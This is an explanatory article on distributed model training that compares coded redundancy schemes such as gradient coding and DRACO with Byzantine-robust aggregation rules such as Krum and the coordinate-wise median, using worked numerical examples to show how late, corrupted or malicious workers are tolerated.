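# Coded redundancy in distributed model training: can it replace Byzantine-robust aggregation?

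## What can go wrong with a worker's gradient, and what does redundancy offer?

Distributed training splits the work of training one machine-learning model among many machines, because a large model would take a single machine far too long. Every step of training then depends on machines that may run slowly, break down, miscalculate or, where strangers own them, be rigged to return false answers. Coded redundancy is one protection. Engineers give several machines overlapping work, arranged so that the correct result can be worked out from the sound answers alone. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, which let a scratched CD play and a space probe send back a clear picture. The main alternative, Byzantine-robust aggregation, duplicates no work. It combines the machines' answers by a rule, such as a median, that limits how much a minority of bad answers can change the result.

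### One step of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower its loss, which measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step slightly lowers each parameter whose entry is positive and slightly raises each one whose entry is negative.

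The gradient for a batch of examples is the sum of the gradients for the single examples, so the work is easy to divide. In data-parallel training, each of n workers has the current model and a share of the batch. (A worker is a machine, or a group of machines acting as one.) Each worker computes a partial gradient, the gradient on its own share, and the partial gradients add up to the full gradient, which is used to update the model. In the simplest case, illustrated in *Gradient Coding* (Tandon, Lei and colleagues, 2017), three workers compute g₁, g₂ and g₃ and send them to a coordinator, which adds them, updates the model and sends it back.

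Most large models train without such a central node. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes the chips finishing the step with an all-reduce, a collective operation that gives each chip the sum of all the local gradients. The guide puts the limit of this plain form of data parallelism at about 9 billion parameters on one type of Google chip, because each chip must hold the entire model and the optimizer's records. Engineers split larger models across chips, so a "worker" may be a group of chips that together hold one copy.

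Suppose a model has one parameter and five workers, whose partial gradients are 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. Their average is 1.0. (The coordinator could equally use the sum, which differs only by a constant factor.) If the third worker sends −504 instead of 1.0, the other four gradients still add up to 4.0, but the average becomes (4 − 504)/5 = −100, so the model takes a step 100 times too long in the wrong direction.

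The choice of −100 is arbitrary. A worker that has seen the other messages can produce any average U by sending nU minus their sum. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works against every weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, for vectors of any length. Reweighting the workers therefore doesn't help unless someone knows which worker should get a weight of zero.

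### Late, missing, wrong, malicious

The mildest fault is lateness. A straggler is a worker whose gradient arrives too late to be useful, or never arrives. It slows the whole job because a training step cannot end until the last gradient is in. On cheap rented cloud machines, Tandon and colleagues saw some workers take five times as long as the rest, and the same machines stayed slow for hours. Expensive clusters have stragglers too. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 3,079 language-model training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how fast each would have run without stragglers. They found that stragglers had slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10%.

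A crashed machine sends nothing, which is equivalent to lateness for a coordinator that has stopped waiting. Tandon and colleagues treat crashes this way, allowing stragglers to be arbitrarily slow or to fail completely.

The problem is harder when a worker's answer arrives on time but is wrong. This can happen through silent data corruption, a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without any error signal. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that flipping a single bit can change a value enormously. Training often stores numbers in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, in which eight bits, numbered here from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), form an exponent that sets the scale. If bit j flips from zero to one, the value grows by a factor of 2 to the power 2ʲ, provided the result is still finite. For the top bit the factor is 2¹²⁸, which turns a gradient entry of 0.001 into roughly 3.4 ×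 10³⁵. A flip from one to zero shrinks the value and does little harm. Gradients are mostly small numbers, which have many zeros among their exponent bits, so they are vulnerable to the flips that enlarge them.

The last problem is workers that are deliberately wrong. A Byzantine worker may send anything, and in the model used in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), such workers may also have complete knowledge of the system and collude. The model deliberately assumes the worst case. Yin and colleagues count crashes and faulty hardware among the reasons for using it, since a defence that works against a clever attacker also works against these faults. They also warn that an attacker doesn't need to send a value as extreme as −504, because moderate values are hard to spot and can still do significant damage.

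Some projects now train models over the internet with anyone who joins, so they have to plan for dishonest workers, even if sabotage may seem far-fetched inside one company's data centre. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how untrusted peers, free to join and leave, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. *Agora* (2026) presents a system for the same kind of open participation.

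### Erasures and errors

In coding theory, all these faults are either erasures, where a contribution is known to be missing, or errors, where a contribution is wrong but looks valid. Late and crashed workers cause erasures, while corrupted and malicious ones cause errors.

Whether a fault counts as an erasure or an error depends partly on the system around the worker. If a check catches a miscalculation, the coordinator can discard the message, which turns the error into an erasure. An erasure can also become an error. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, a server that receives no vector from a worker acts as if the worker had sent zero, and so discards the one useful fact about an erasure, which is where it happened.

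The amount of redundancy a system needs depends on whether reports go missing or arrive with wrong values. The repetition code, which sends everything several times, shows why. Suppose the true value is 7 and two workers report it. If one report goes missing, the coordinator can still use the other. If the reports are 7 and 9, the coordinator knows there is an error but can't tell which report to believe. Two copies are therefore enough to recover from one erasure, but only to detect one error. With a third copy, the coordinator can take the majority value, so 7, 9, 7 gives 7. But if two of the three workers are faulty and agree, 9, 9, 7 gives 9, and the coordinator has no more reason to suspect an incorrect result than when only one worker was faulty.

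A code is a set of permitted strings, called codewords. Its minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which two different codewords differ. According to Zuckerman's *Lecture Notes on Coding Theory* (2018), a code with minimum distance d can correct d − 1 erasures, detect d − 1 errors, or correct ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors, where the brackets mean "round down".

Any two codewords differ in at least d positions. Erasing d − 1 positions therefore leaves at least one where they differ, so only one codeword fits what remains. Changing up to d − 1 positions cannot produce another codeword, so the error is detectable. Correcting the error also requires the received string to be closer to the original codeword than to any other, which is guaranteed only if fewer than d/2 positions have changed.

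Repeating a value ℓ times gives d = ℓ, so surviving s erasures takes s + 1 copies and correcting s errors takes 2s + 1. Here s is the fault budget, the largest number of faulty workers that a scheme is designed to tolerate. For gradients, the replication factor r is the average number of workers that compute each partial gradient. Tandon and colleagues proved that the minimum r is s + 1 when workers are missing, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *DRACO* that it is 2s + 1 when they are malicious.

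It should be a little surprising that codes for gradients do no better than plain repetition, because repetition is a wasteful code. Zuckerman's notes include a code that achieves distance 2 by appending a single check bit to a message of any length, whereas repetition would send the whole message twice. In ordinary communication, however, the sender has the message before encoding it, while in training the workers have to compute it. A worker can save bandwidth by sending the sum of ten partial gradients as one vector, but it has to compute all ten first. *Gradient coding*, the general name for schemes in which workers compute several partial gradients and send a combination of them, can therefore reduce communication far more easily than computation.

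### Limiting the damage instead

Robust aggregation keeps the bad message but limits its effect on the result. The coordinate-wise median, which Yin and colleagues analyse, takes the median of the workers' values separately for each parameter. In the example above, four honest workers sent 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3. Whatever the fifth sends, the median of the five lies between 0.9 and 1.2.

Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, uses distances between whole vectors. It assumes at most f Byzantine workers among n, with 2f + 2 < n. Each message's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 messages nearest to it. The coordinator uses the message with the lowest score and drops the rest. With −504 as the fifth message and f = 1, each score counts two neighbours, and the message 1.2 has the lowest score, 0.10.

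Krum counts only near neighbours to guard against collusion. A simpler rule would pick the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to *all* the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show how two Byzantine workers can beat it. For example, if five honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, one attacker can send 1,195 to pull up the average, and the other can send 200, which is then the exact average of all seven messages. No point has a smaller total squared distance to the messages than their average, so the simpler rule selects 200. With f = 2, Krum counts only the three nearest neighbours, so 200 scores about 119,000, while no honest message scores above 1.

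These rules bound the deviation from the true gradient. Krum's expected output is guaranteed to point broadly the same way as the gradient, but only if the workers' estimates are not too noisy. For five workers and one fault, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the true gradient to be more than about 4.2 times as long as the typical error of an honest worker's estimate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, under a fairly weak assumption about the noise, the error of the coordinate-wise median grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and proposes other estimators that avoid this growth.

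Some deviation is unavoidable in this approach. Yin and colleagues showed that, at least for strongly convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point), no algorithm can reduce the error below a term proportional to the fraction of Byzantine workers. But in their setting each worker has its own data, so when one sends a false gradient, no other worker can supply the correct one. Coding removes this obstacle by giving copies of the same data to several workers.

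Coding aims to recover the exact full gradient that fault-free workers would have produced, no matter what up to s faulty workers send. Chen and colleagues point out that if this succeeds, every update is identical to that of a fault-free run, so any proof that the training method converges still holds. Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, add that approximate rules can slow training and may do poorly when workers hold different kinds of data, because an honest worker with unusual examples looks much like an attacker.

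Unlike coded redundancy, robust aggregation requires no repeated gradient computation, and it tolerates many more faults. Krum allows up to 498 faulty workers among 1,000. A code that corrects 100 arbitrary errors needs each partial gradient computed 201 times.

So can coding replace robust aggregation in the training of large models? Cost is one part of the answer. The other is whether real training meets the four assumptions behind exact recovery:

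1. The fault budget is known. Someone has to choose s before training starts, and a majority vote with too many colluding workers returns their answer. Krum needs a figure for f too, so this burden is not peculiar to codes.
2. Honest copies agree. A decoder finds errors by comparing answers that ought to be identical. Hofmeister and colleagues build this in by treating gradient entries as symbols from a finite alphabet. On real hardware it is less obvious: when Xia and colleagues repeated fault-free training runs of a small language model, the final losses differed by up to about 0.0005.
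3. The data may be copied. Hofmeister and colleagues have a main node that owns the dataset and hands out samples as it pleases. In federated learning the examples sit on people's own phones and computers, and sending them to other workers would defeat the purpose.
4. The decoder is trustworthy. If the machine that combines the messages is faulty, sound messages are no help. Blanchard and colleagues make the same assumption about their server, and suggest replicating it. With all-reduce there is a further difficulty, because no single node gathers the separate messages that a decoder would have to compare.

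## How can the full gradient be recovered when workers are missing?

Erasures (missing results) are easier to code against than errors (wrong results). If each of three workers computes one partial gradient and one worker is late, its gradient for that step can't be recovered from the other two. Redundancy solves this by having each worker compute two partial gradients: worker 1 computes g₁ and g₂, worker 2 computes g₂ and g₃, and worker 3 computes g₁ and g₃. Any two workers then hold all three partial gradients between them.

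Workers could send both of their gradients separately, but that would double the traffic. Sending only the sum of the two doesn't work, since no combination of g₁ + g₂ and g₂ + g₃ equals g₁ + g₂ + g₃. The coordinator could wait to see which worker is late and then ask, for example, worker 1 for g₁ + g₂ and worker 2 for g₃, but that adds a round of messages to the step.

Tandon and colleagues avoid the extra round with fixed combinations, which the workers can send without knowing who will be late:

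- Worker 1 sends f₁ = g₁/2 + g₂.
- Worker 2 sends f₂ = g₂ − g₃.
- Worker 3 sends f₃ = g₁/2 + g₃.

If a model has one parameter, and g₁ = 4, g₂ = 1 and g₃ = 3, the full gradient is 8. The messages are then f₁ = 3, f₂ = −2 and f₃ = 5, and any two of them are enough to recover the full gradient.

| Late worker | What the coordinator computes | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2f₁ − f₂ | 6 + 2 = 8 |
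| 2 | f₁ + f₃ | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 1 | f₂ + 2f₃ | −2 + 10 = 8 |

With more parameters, the coordinator applies the same formula to every entry of the vectors.

### The general condition

The encoding matrix is a table of the workers' coefficients, with one row per worker and one column per share. For the code above, its rows are (1/2, 1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1/2, 0, 1). A zero means that the worker doesn't have to compute that share.

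The coordinator multiplies each message by a weight and adds the results, which is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the matrix's rows. This gives the full gradient for all possible partial gradients only if the weighted rows sum to (1, 1, 1). The span of a set of rows is the set of all vectors that can be formed this way. The coordinator can therefore recover the full gradient with any s workers missing exactly when the all-ones vector lies in the span of every set of n − s rows.

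The right weights depend only on which workers have responded, so the coordinator could compute them in advance. But there may be many cases (142,506 for 30 workers and s = 5), so it is usually simpler to solve the equations once the responses are in.

A matrix with a one in every position always works, because each worker computes the whole batch and any single answer is enough. Less redundancy can also work, but if up to s workers may be late in a step, every share needs at least s + 1 copies. With only s copies or fewer, all the workers that compute a share may be late in the same step, and the coordinator then cannot recover the full gradient because no message that arrives contains anything about that share.

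If the work is evenly divided among n workers, tolerating any s late ones requires each worker to process a fraction (s + 1)/n of the batch, compared with 1/n in an uncoded system. Tolerating any five late workers therefore takes six times the computation of an uncoded system, whether there are ten workers or ten thousand.

### Two ways to assign the shares

Tandon and colleagues give two constructions that need exactly s + 1 copies of each share. In the fractional repetition scheme, the workers form teams of s + 1, and every worker in a team computes the same shares and sends their plain sum. With six workers and s = 2, one trio computes shares 1 to 3 and the other computes shares 4 to 6. If any two workers are late, the coordinator still receives at least one sum from each trio, and it adds one from each to get the full gradient. The scheme can sometimes tolerate more than s late workers.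 Of the 20 possible sets of three late workers, only two include a whole trio, and even four late workers do no harm if two are from each trio.

Fractional repetition requires n to be a multiple of s + 1. The cyclic scheme works for any n. Worker 1 computes shares 1 to s + 1, worker 2 computes shares 2 to s + 2, and so on, wrapping round at the end. Plain sums are no longer enough, so the designer has to find suitable coefficients:

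1. Choose s random linear equations in n unknowns, making the coefficients of each equation add up to zero. The all-ones vector then satisfies all of them.
2. For each worker, find a row that satisfies the s equations and is zero outside the worker's own shares. That leaves s + 1 unknowns for s equations, so there is always a solution other than all zeros.

The vectors that satisfy all s equations form a space of dimension n − s. Every worker's row lies in this space, and so does the all-ones vector. Tandon and colleagues proved that any n − s of the rows are linearly independent with probability 1. Those rows therefore span the space, so they can be combined to give the all-ones vector, as decoding requires.

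The three-worker code is a small case of this. Its one equation is 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ = 0, which (1, 1, 1) and all three rows satisfy.

*Gradient Coding from Cyclic MDS Codes and Expander Graphs* (Raviv, Tamo and colleagues, 2017) replaced the random equations with classical codes in which shifting a codeword by one place gives another codeword. Every worker then uses the same list of coefficients, shifted to its own position, and the coordinator can find its weights faster.

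### Slow workers that still do some work

The proof that each share needs s + 1 copies assumes that a late worker contributes nothing, but often it is only slow. Tandon and colleagues describe a variant for stragglers that take at most α times as long as a normal worker, where α is known.

With three workers, one of which may be a straggler, and α = 2, the batch is split into nine parts. Each worker gets two private parts that no other worker has. The remaining three parts are shared using the code above, with each worker computing two of them. Each worker first computes the gradients for its private parts and sends their sum, then computes its two coded parts and sends the combination. A normal worker finishes all four parts in the time a half-speed worker needs for two. By then the coordinator has the sums from all the private parts and two of the three coded messages, which is enough to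 recover the full gradient. A normal worker has processed 4/9 of the batch, compared with 2/3 in the original code.

This scheme requires a second message from every worker and depends on α. Each worker also holds some data that no other worker has, so that data is unavailable if the worker crashes. The scheme saves less work as stragglers get slower. For s = 1, a normal worker does two-thirds of the work required by the original code when α = 2, but five-sixths when α = 5, the worst slowdown on the rented machines.

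### The 2017 experiments

Tandon and colleagues tested their codes on some of the cheapest machines in Amazon's EC2 cloud by training logistic regression, a simple model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes. In one experiment, twelve m1.small machines trained on artificial data with 100 features, and the program paused one or two randomly chosen workers in each step. Longer pauses slowed the uncoded system, but the coded systems did not have to wait for the paused workers.

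The other experiment had only natural delays. Clusters of 10, 20 and 30 t2.micro machines trained a model with 241,915 parameters on 26,200 requests for access to company resources. The comparison method split the data without copies and ignored stragglers, updating the model as soon as n − s workers had responded. For the same training time, the coded runs did clearly better on held-out data.

The runs behind that result differed in their optimiser as well as in whether their gradients were complete. The coded runs used Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a form of gradient descent with momentum that can converge much faster. The runs that ignored stragglers used plain gradient descent with a shrinking step size. Tandon and colleagues chose this because errors can build up in Nesterov's method when gradients are noisy, and they count the freedom to use it as an advantage of coding. That may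 be fair, but they did not measure the instability, and the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the complete gradients and how much from the optimiser.

Raviv and colleagues later used the same dataset on 30 and 50 machines, with plain gradient descent for every method. Exact coding still beat ignoring the stragglers, so acceleration alone does not explain its advantage. However, the step-size rules still differed, and the curves show progress per step, which leaves out the extra computation the copies require. With exact coding, each worker did 6 times the uncoded work on 30 machines and 11 times on 50.

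On such machines the extra work could add little time. Tandon and colleagues found that communication was the bottleneck in several of their set-ups, so additional computation hardly lengthened a step. They say gradient coding is most useful in this situation. Where computation is the bottleneck, doing six times the work takes close to six times as long.

### When is it enough to drop late workers?

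These experiments used the whole dataset in every step, a setting where a complete gradient is valuable. Bitar, Wootters and El Rouayheb (2019) point out in *Stochastic Gradient Coding for Straggler Mitigation in Distributed Learning* that, for convex problems, descent converges faster with the full gradient than with random samples of the data.

Large models, however, train on minibatches, which are random samples of the data, so even the complete gradient of a batch is only an estimate. If the late workers are also random, dropping them only makes the sample smaller. With 50 workers and five late, the typical error of the gradient grows by a factor of √(50/45), or about 5%. A code that guaranteed recovery of the missing five workers' gradients would require every worker to do six times as much computation. It takes far less computation to use 55 workers and move on when 50 have answered,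 an approach that Tandon and colleagues credit to earlier work.

Copies look even worse when fresh data are plentiful. Suppose that a tenth of the answers are late in each step and that every worker has time to process twice as many examples. Using the extra time on new examples halves the variance of the gradient, whereas using it on copies of other workers' examples lowers the variance by at most 10%, even if the copies recover the whole missing tenth.

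All this assumes that which workers are late is unrelated to the data they hold. Suppose ten workers each keep a fixed tenth of the dataset and one is always too slow to be counted. The model then never learns from that worker's examples. Tandon and colleagues warn that the damage is worst when a few examples contain information found nowhere else, as with a rare category.

Reassigning the data among workers at every step removes this bias, because a slow worker then has different examples each time. It does not help when the examples cause the delay. In some models, gradients take longer to compute for longer sequences, so a system that drops late gradients will tend to drop long sequences, whichever worker has them. Whether dropping is safe therefore depends on why workers are slow.

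### Approximate gradient coding

Raviv and colleagues proposed a compromise of keeping a few copies and accepting a gradient that is slightly wrong. The error depends on the weight that each share receives in the coordinator's sum. Every share has weight 1 in the full gradient, and the error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from 1. If a system without copies ignores s late workers, s shares have weight 0 and the error is √s. The distance between the computed gradient and the true one is at most this error times a factor that depends on the partial gradients.

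*Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding* (Munim and Ramamoorthy, 2026) builds codes from block designs, arrangements in which any two workers have the same number of shares in common. One of its designs has seven workers and seven shares. The workers can hold shares {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7} and {3,5,6}, so each share has three copies and any two workers have exactly one share in common.

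In the simplest version, every worker sends a plain sum. If one worker is late, the coordinator does best by multiplying each of the six answers by 3/8. The late worker's three shares have two copies left, so each gets a weight of 0.75, while the other four each get 1.125. The error is 0.5, half the error without copies, and by symmetry it is the same whichever worker is late.

A cyclic code with three copies would recover the gradient exactly when one or two workers are late, so the design is worse in those cases. The design has an advantage when more workers are late than planned. With three late, its error is 1, compared with about 1.7 for a system without copies, while an exact code built for two stragglers offers no guarantee.

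For larger systems, Raviv and colleagues use a graph in which each node stands for both a worker and a share, and has r neighbours. Each worker computes the shares of its r neighbours and sends their average. The coordinator adds up the answers and multiplies by n/(n − s) to make up for the s missing answers. The error is at most (λ/r) × √(ns/(n − s)), where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the graph's adjacency matrix, which records which nodes are neighbours. λ is small in an expander, a sparse graph so well connected that no small group of workers can hold all the copies of many shares.

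The gain varies a lot with the graph. Raviv and colleagues describe an easily built graph for 500 workers, with eight copies of each share. With 50 workers late, its error bound is 6.6, 7% lower than the 7.1 for ignoring them, but it requires eight times the computation. A better graph, which is harder to construct, has 2,448 workers and 14 copies of each share. With 100 workers late, its error bound is 5.3, compared with 10 for ignoring them. Recovering the gradient exactly with that many late workers would take 101 copies.

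There is also a limit to how small an error any such code can guarantee. If each worker computes at most r shares, some group of s workers always holds every copy of about s/r shares. When those s workers are late, the shares are lost, and the error is at least √(s/r), with s/r rounded down. Halving the worst-case error therefore takes roughly four times as many copies.

### Random and worst-case stragglers

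Far fewer copies are usually enough when workers are late at random than in the worst case. If fractional repetition puts the same 2,448 workers into teams of three, the gradient is incomplete only when all three members of some team are late. With 100 workers late at random, three copies give the exact gradient in about 95% of steps. Guaranteeing it in every step, whichever 100 workers are late, takes 101 copies.

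But the worst selection of 100 missing workers would take out 33 whole teams and 99 shares, for an error of 9.9, which is almost the same as with no copies. An expander protects against such a selection, unlike fractional repetition. The worst case can matter even though no opponent is choosing the stragglers, because machines on the same network switch can disappear together. A team made up of such machines could lose every copy of its shares at once.

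In tests by Raviv and colleagues on random graphs with 30 and 50 workers, the average error for randomly chosen stragglers was below their theoretical bound. In their EC2 runs, approximate codes did only slightly worse than exact coding and considerably better than ignoring the stragglers. These runs used three copies of the data with five stragglers among 30 workers, and five copies with ten stragglers among 50.

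Stochastic gradient coding, the method of Bitar and colleagues, assumes that each worker is late with probability p, independently in every step. The gradient of an example with r copies then arrives r(1 − p) times on average, so the workers divide it by r(1 − p) before sending it, and the coordinator adds up whatever arrives. The sum equals the full gradient on average. The variance of each example's weight is p/(r(1 − p)), so storing two copies instead of one halves it. Bitar and colleagues also distribute the copies so that the number of workers holding both of any two examples is proportional to the product of their numbers of copies, which keeps different examples from going missing together too often.

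For linear regression, they proved that the squared distance to the best solution shrinks exponentially at first, and that its bound then falls in proportion to 1/(rT), where r is the number of copies and T is the number of steps. Doubling the copies lowers this bound as much as doubling the steps and takes the same amount of computation, so copying is worthwhile only if each step has other overhead, such as communication.

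Bitar and colleagues simulated ten workers training on 1,000 artificial examples. Storing about two copies of each example led to a lower final error than simply ignoring stragglers, but did not change the speed of the early phase. When the same workers were late for several steps in a row, convergence slowed and the final error rose, even with the copies.

### Shorter messages

Extra copies can also reduce communication. Munim and Ramamoorthy describe an established trade-off for exact codes, in which s + m copies of each share let the system tolerate s late workers while each message is 1/m as long as the gradient. The three-worker system, with two copies of each share, can therefore either lose one worker or, if no worker is late, halve the length of its messages.

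To see how, split each partial gradient into a first half aᵢ and a second half bᵢ. Worker 1 sends a₁ + a₂ − b₂, worker 2 sends a₃ + b₂, and worker 3 sends b₁ + b₃ − a₃. The first two messages add up to the first half of the full gradient, and the last two add up to the second half. (Lossy compression shortens messages too, but it makes the values inexact before any decoding begins.)

The older codes for this trade-off rely on fitting polynomials, which magnifies rounding errors. Munim and Ramamoorthy call these codes essentially unusable with twenty or more workers. Their own codes, which apply random plus and minus signs to a block design or a similar structure, recover the gradient only approximately. The coordinator looks for the weights that bring the combination of the workers' results closest to the full gradient.

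In a test with 31 workers, six copies and half-length messages, an exact code had no error with up to four late workers, but its error rose steeply beyond that, while the new code's error increased gradually. However, the block-design version does not recover the exact gradient even when every worker responds.

Munim and Ramamoorthy also trained a network with about 102,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, with each worker late a quarter of the time. Their codes converged faster than a baseline in which the workers use the same coefficients for both halves of the gradient. That baseline is weak because the coordinator can never separate the halves, and the comparison does not show how the codes would perform against ordinary full-length messages.

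### Workers that are not equally slow

Machines differ in how often they are late, so assuming one probability for all of them is crude. Song and Choi (2025), in *Approximate Gradient Coding for Distributed Learning with Heterogeneous Stragglers*, give each worker i its own probability pᵢ of being late and look for the code that gives the correct gradient on average and has the smallest bound on its variance. This code gives each worker a total weight proportional to (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, so a worker that is late a tenth of the time gets nine times the weight of one that is late half the time.

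These codes need fewer than two copies per share on average. In one version, neighbouring workers have one share in common, and every other share is held by only one worker. The coordinator scales up the answers of slow workers when they arrive, so their data still contributes. If a worker is late nine times out of ten, the examples that only it holds are weighted tenfold when it answers on time. This removes the bias but adds noise. Scaling cannot compensate for a worker that never answers.

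The method also requires knowing in advance how likely each worker is to miss its deadline. Song and Choi acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to estimate, and suggest counting each worker's past misses.

The experiments used two models that find objects in photographs, one with 5.4 million parameters and one with about 34 million. The smaller model was trained with 10 and with 100 simulated workers. In both cases the new codes came close to training without stragglers and beat earlier approximate codes that used about two copies.

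The simulated conditions were very harsh, though. By the formula Song and Choi used, each worker was late in 82% to 99% of steps in the harsher of two settings, so on average only about one in ten responded on time. In the milder setting, about four in ten did. A method that fails under these conditions might still be adequate in a cluster where most workers are on time.

The differences between the methods also depended on the optimiser. They became notably smaller when Song and Choi repeated one comparison with Adam, which is common in training large language models and adjusts each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Song and Choi attributed this to Adam's ability to suppress noise.

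Missing workers also make Adam's steps too short, because they add noise that inflates its running average of squared gradients. Song and Choi therefore had the coordinator decode each set of messages twice, using different weights for the gradient and its square. This improved the results, but they say the approach needs further study. Their larger model is about 2,000 times smaller than the 72-billion-parameter language model that volunteers trained over the internet.

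## How can corrupted gradients be corrected exactly?

The three-worker code recovers the full gradient when one worker is late, but not when one sends a wrong message. Suppose g₁ = 1, g₂ = 2 and g₃ = 3, so the full gradient is 6. The correct messages are f₁ = g₁/2 + g₂ = 2.5, f₂ = g₂ − g₃ = −1 and f₃ = g₁/2 + g₃ = 3.5. If worker 1 sends 3.5 instead of 2.5, each pair of messages gives a different value for the full gradient.

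| Messages used | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2f₁ − f₂ | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | f₁ + f₃ | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | f₂ + 2f₃ | 6 |

The coordinator can detect an error but cannot tell which answer is right. The answer is 6 if worker 1's message is wrong, 7 if worker 2's is and 8 if worker 3's is. Codes for stragglers do not carry over directly to Byzantine workers because the coordinator does not know which messages to leave out, as *Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (Data, Song and Diggavi, 2019) points out.

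### DRACO

Chen and colleagues designed DRACO to recover the full gradient even when some workers send corrupted gradients. An assignment determines which shares of the batch each worker processes. An encoder combines each worker's partial gradients into one vector, the same length as the full gradient, and a decoder recovers the full gradient from the n vectors received. Ordinary training fits the same description, with one share per worker, no encoding and a decoder that adds up the messages. So does robust aggregation, whose decoder is a median or a similar rule.

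Chen and colleagues assume that up to s workers may be Byzantine in any step, and that these workers have unlimited computing power and the entire dataset. The faulty workers may differ from step to step.

### Why every share needs 2s + 1 copies

Chen and colleagues' minimum of 2s + 1 copies holds for every assignment, encoder and decoder. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali (2021) give a short proof in *Optimal Communication-Computation Trade-Off in Heterogeneous Gradient Coding* by describing two situations the coordinator cannot tell apart.

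Suppose only 2s workers compute a certain share, and we split them into two groups of s, A and B. The share's partial gradient is u in one case and v in another, and all other partial gradients are the same in both cases.

- In one situation the true value is u. Team A is honest, and team B sends what it would have sent if the value were v.
- In the other the true value is v. Team B is honest, and team A sends what it would have sent if the value were u.

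In both cases, team A's messages are consistent with u and team B's with v. The remaining workers' messages do not depend on this share, so they are also the same in both cases. The decoder therefore receives identical messages and returns the same answer. The correct answers differ by v − u, so the decoder is wrong in at least one case, even though only s workers sent false messages. An attack is even easier with fewer than 2s copies, so every share needs at least 2s + 1 copies.

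The three-worker code fails for this reason, since it has only two copies of each share. The workers send 3.5, −1 and 3.5 if g₂ is 2 and worker 1 acts as if it were 3. They send the same messages if g₂ is 3 and worker 2 acts as if it were 2. The full gradient is 6 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the messages are not enough to determine it.

The messages do not contain the missing information, so more computing power would not help the decoder. A decoder that chose at random would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. The proof assumes that the coordinator has only these messages. The scheme by Hofmeister and colleagues needs only s + 1 copies because its coordinator can query the workers further and compute a few gradients itself.

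Each share of the data needs more copies if some workers may also be late. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali show that if t workers may be late and s others may send wrong gradients, each share needs at least t + 2s + 1 copies, since the late workers may all be among those that hold it. Tolerating five of each takes 16 copies. They also show that with linear encoding and t + 2s + m copies, each message can be as short as 1/m of the gradient's length, but no shorter.

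### Correcting errors by majority vote

The simpler of DRACO's two codes is fractional repetition with groups of 2s + 1 workers instead of s + 1. At most s members of a group are faulty, so at least s + 1 of its messages are correct and identical. The coordinator takes the majority vector from each group and adds these vectors.

With s = 1, six workers form two groups of three. Suppose the correct sums for the two groups are 6 and 15. If the coordinator receives 6, 6 and −600 from the first group and 15, 15 and 15 from the second, it computes 6 + 15 = 21. A poster by Chen and colleagues shows the same arrangement withstanding two faulty workers, which it can do if they are in different groups.

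Chen and colleagues trace the idea to John von Neumann, who in 1956 used redundancy and majority votes to make circuits with unreliable parts compute correctly.

Finding the majority can be slow if the coordinator compares every message with every other. A group of 11 has 55 pairs, and each comparison may involve millions of numbers. DRACO instead uses the Boyer–Moore algorithm, which goes through the messages once and stores only a candidate and a counter:

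1. The first message becomes the candidate, and the counter starts at one.
2. Each later message raises the counter by one if it equals the candidate and lowers it by one if it differs.
3. Whenever the counter is at zero, the next message becomes the new candidate, and the counter returns to one.

If the messages are 9, 6, 6, 9 and 6, the algorithm ends with 6 as its candidate. Each time the counter falls, one copy of the candidate cancels one message with a different value. A value sent by more than half the group cannot be cancelled completely, so it is the candidate at the end. For a group of 11, this takes at most ten comparisons.

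The method treats two messages as equal only if every number in them matches, so honest workers must return bit-for-bit identical results, which real hardware does not always produce.

### Honest messages as points on a line

Majority voting requires n to be a multiple of 2s + 1. DRACO's other code, which is cyclic, works for any n that is at least 2s + 1. It assigns shares as the cyclic scheme for stragglers does, but gives each worker 2s + 1 of them. Because the workers hold different sets of shares, even honest messages differ, so the coordinator cannot look for matching messages and instead needs a pattern that all honest ones fit.

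The pattern is easiest to see in a small case of a code by Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali, which uses the same amount of redundancy. Take four workers, four shares and s = 1. Worker j multiplies each partial gradient gₖ by 1 − j/k and sends the sum. The coefficient is zero when k = j, so worker j can skip share j and compute only the other three. Written out, its message is

G − j × (g₁ + g₂/2 + g₃/3 + g₄/4),

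where G is the full gradient. The expression in brackets is the same for every worker, so the four messages, plotted against j, lie on a straight line. G is the height of the line at j = 0.

If the partial gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4, then G = 10 and the expression in brackets is 4, so the workers should send 6, 2, −2 and −6. Suppose that worker 3 sends 4 instead of −2. The other three points still lie on a line, which reaches 10 at j = 0. No other line passes through three of the points, because any three include at least two honest ones, and these determine the correct line. With only three workers and two copies of each share, one false point would leave three different lines, each through two points. The coordinator could not tell which was correct, as with the answers 6, 7 and 8.

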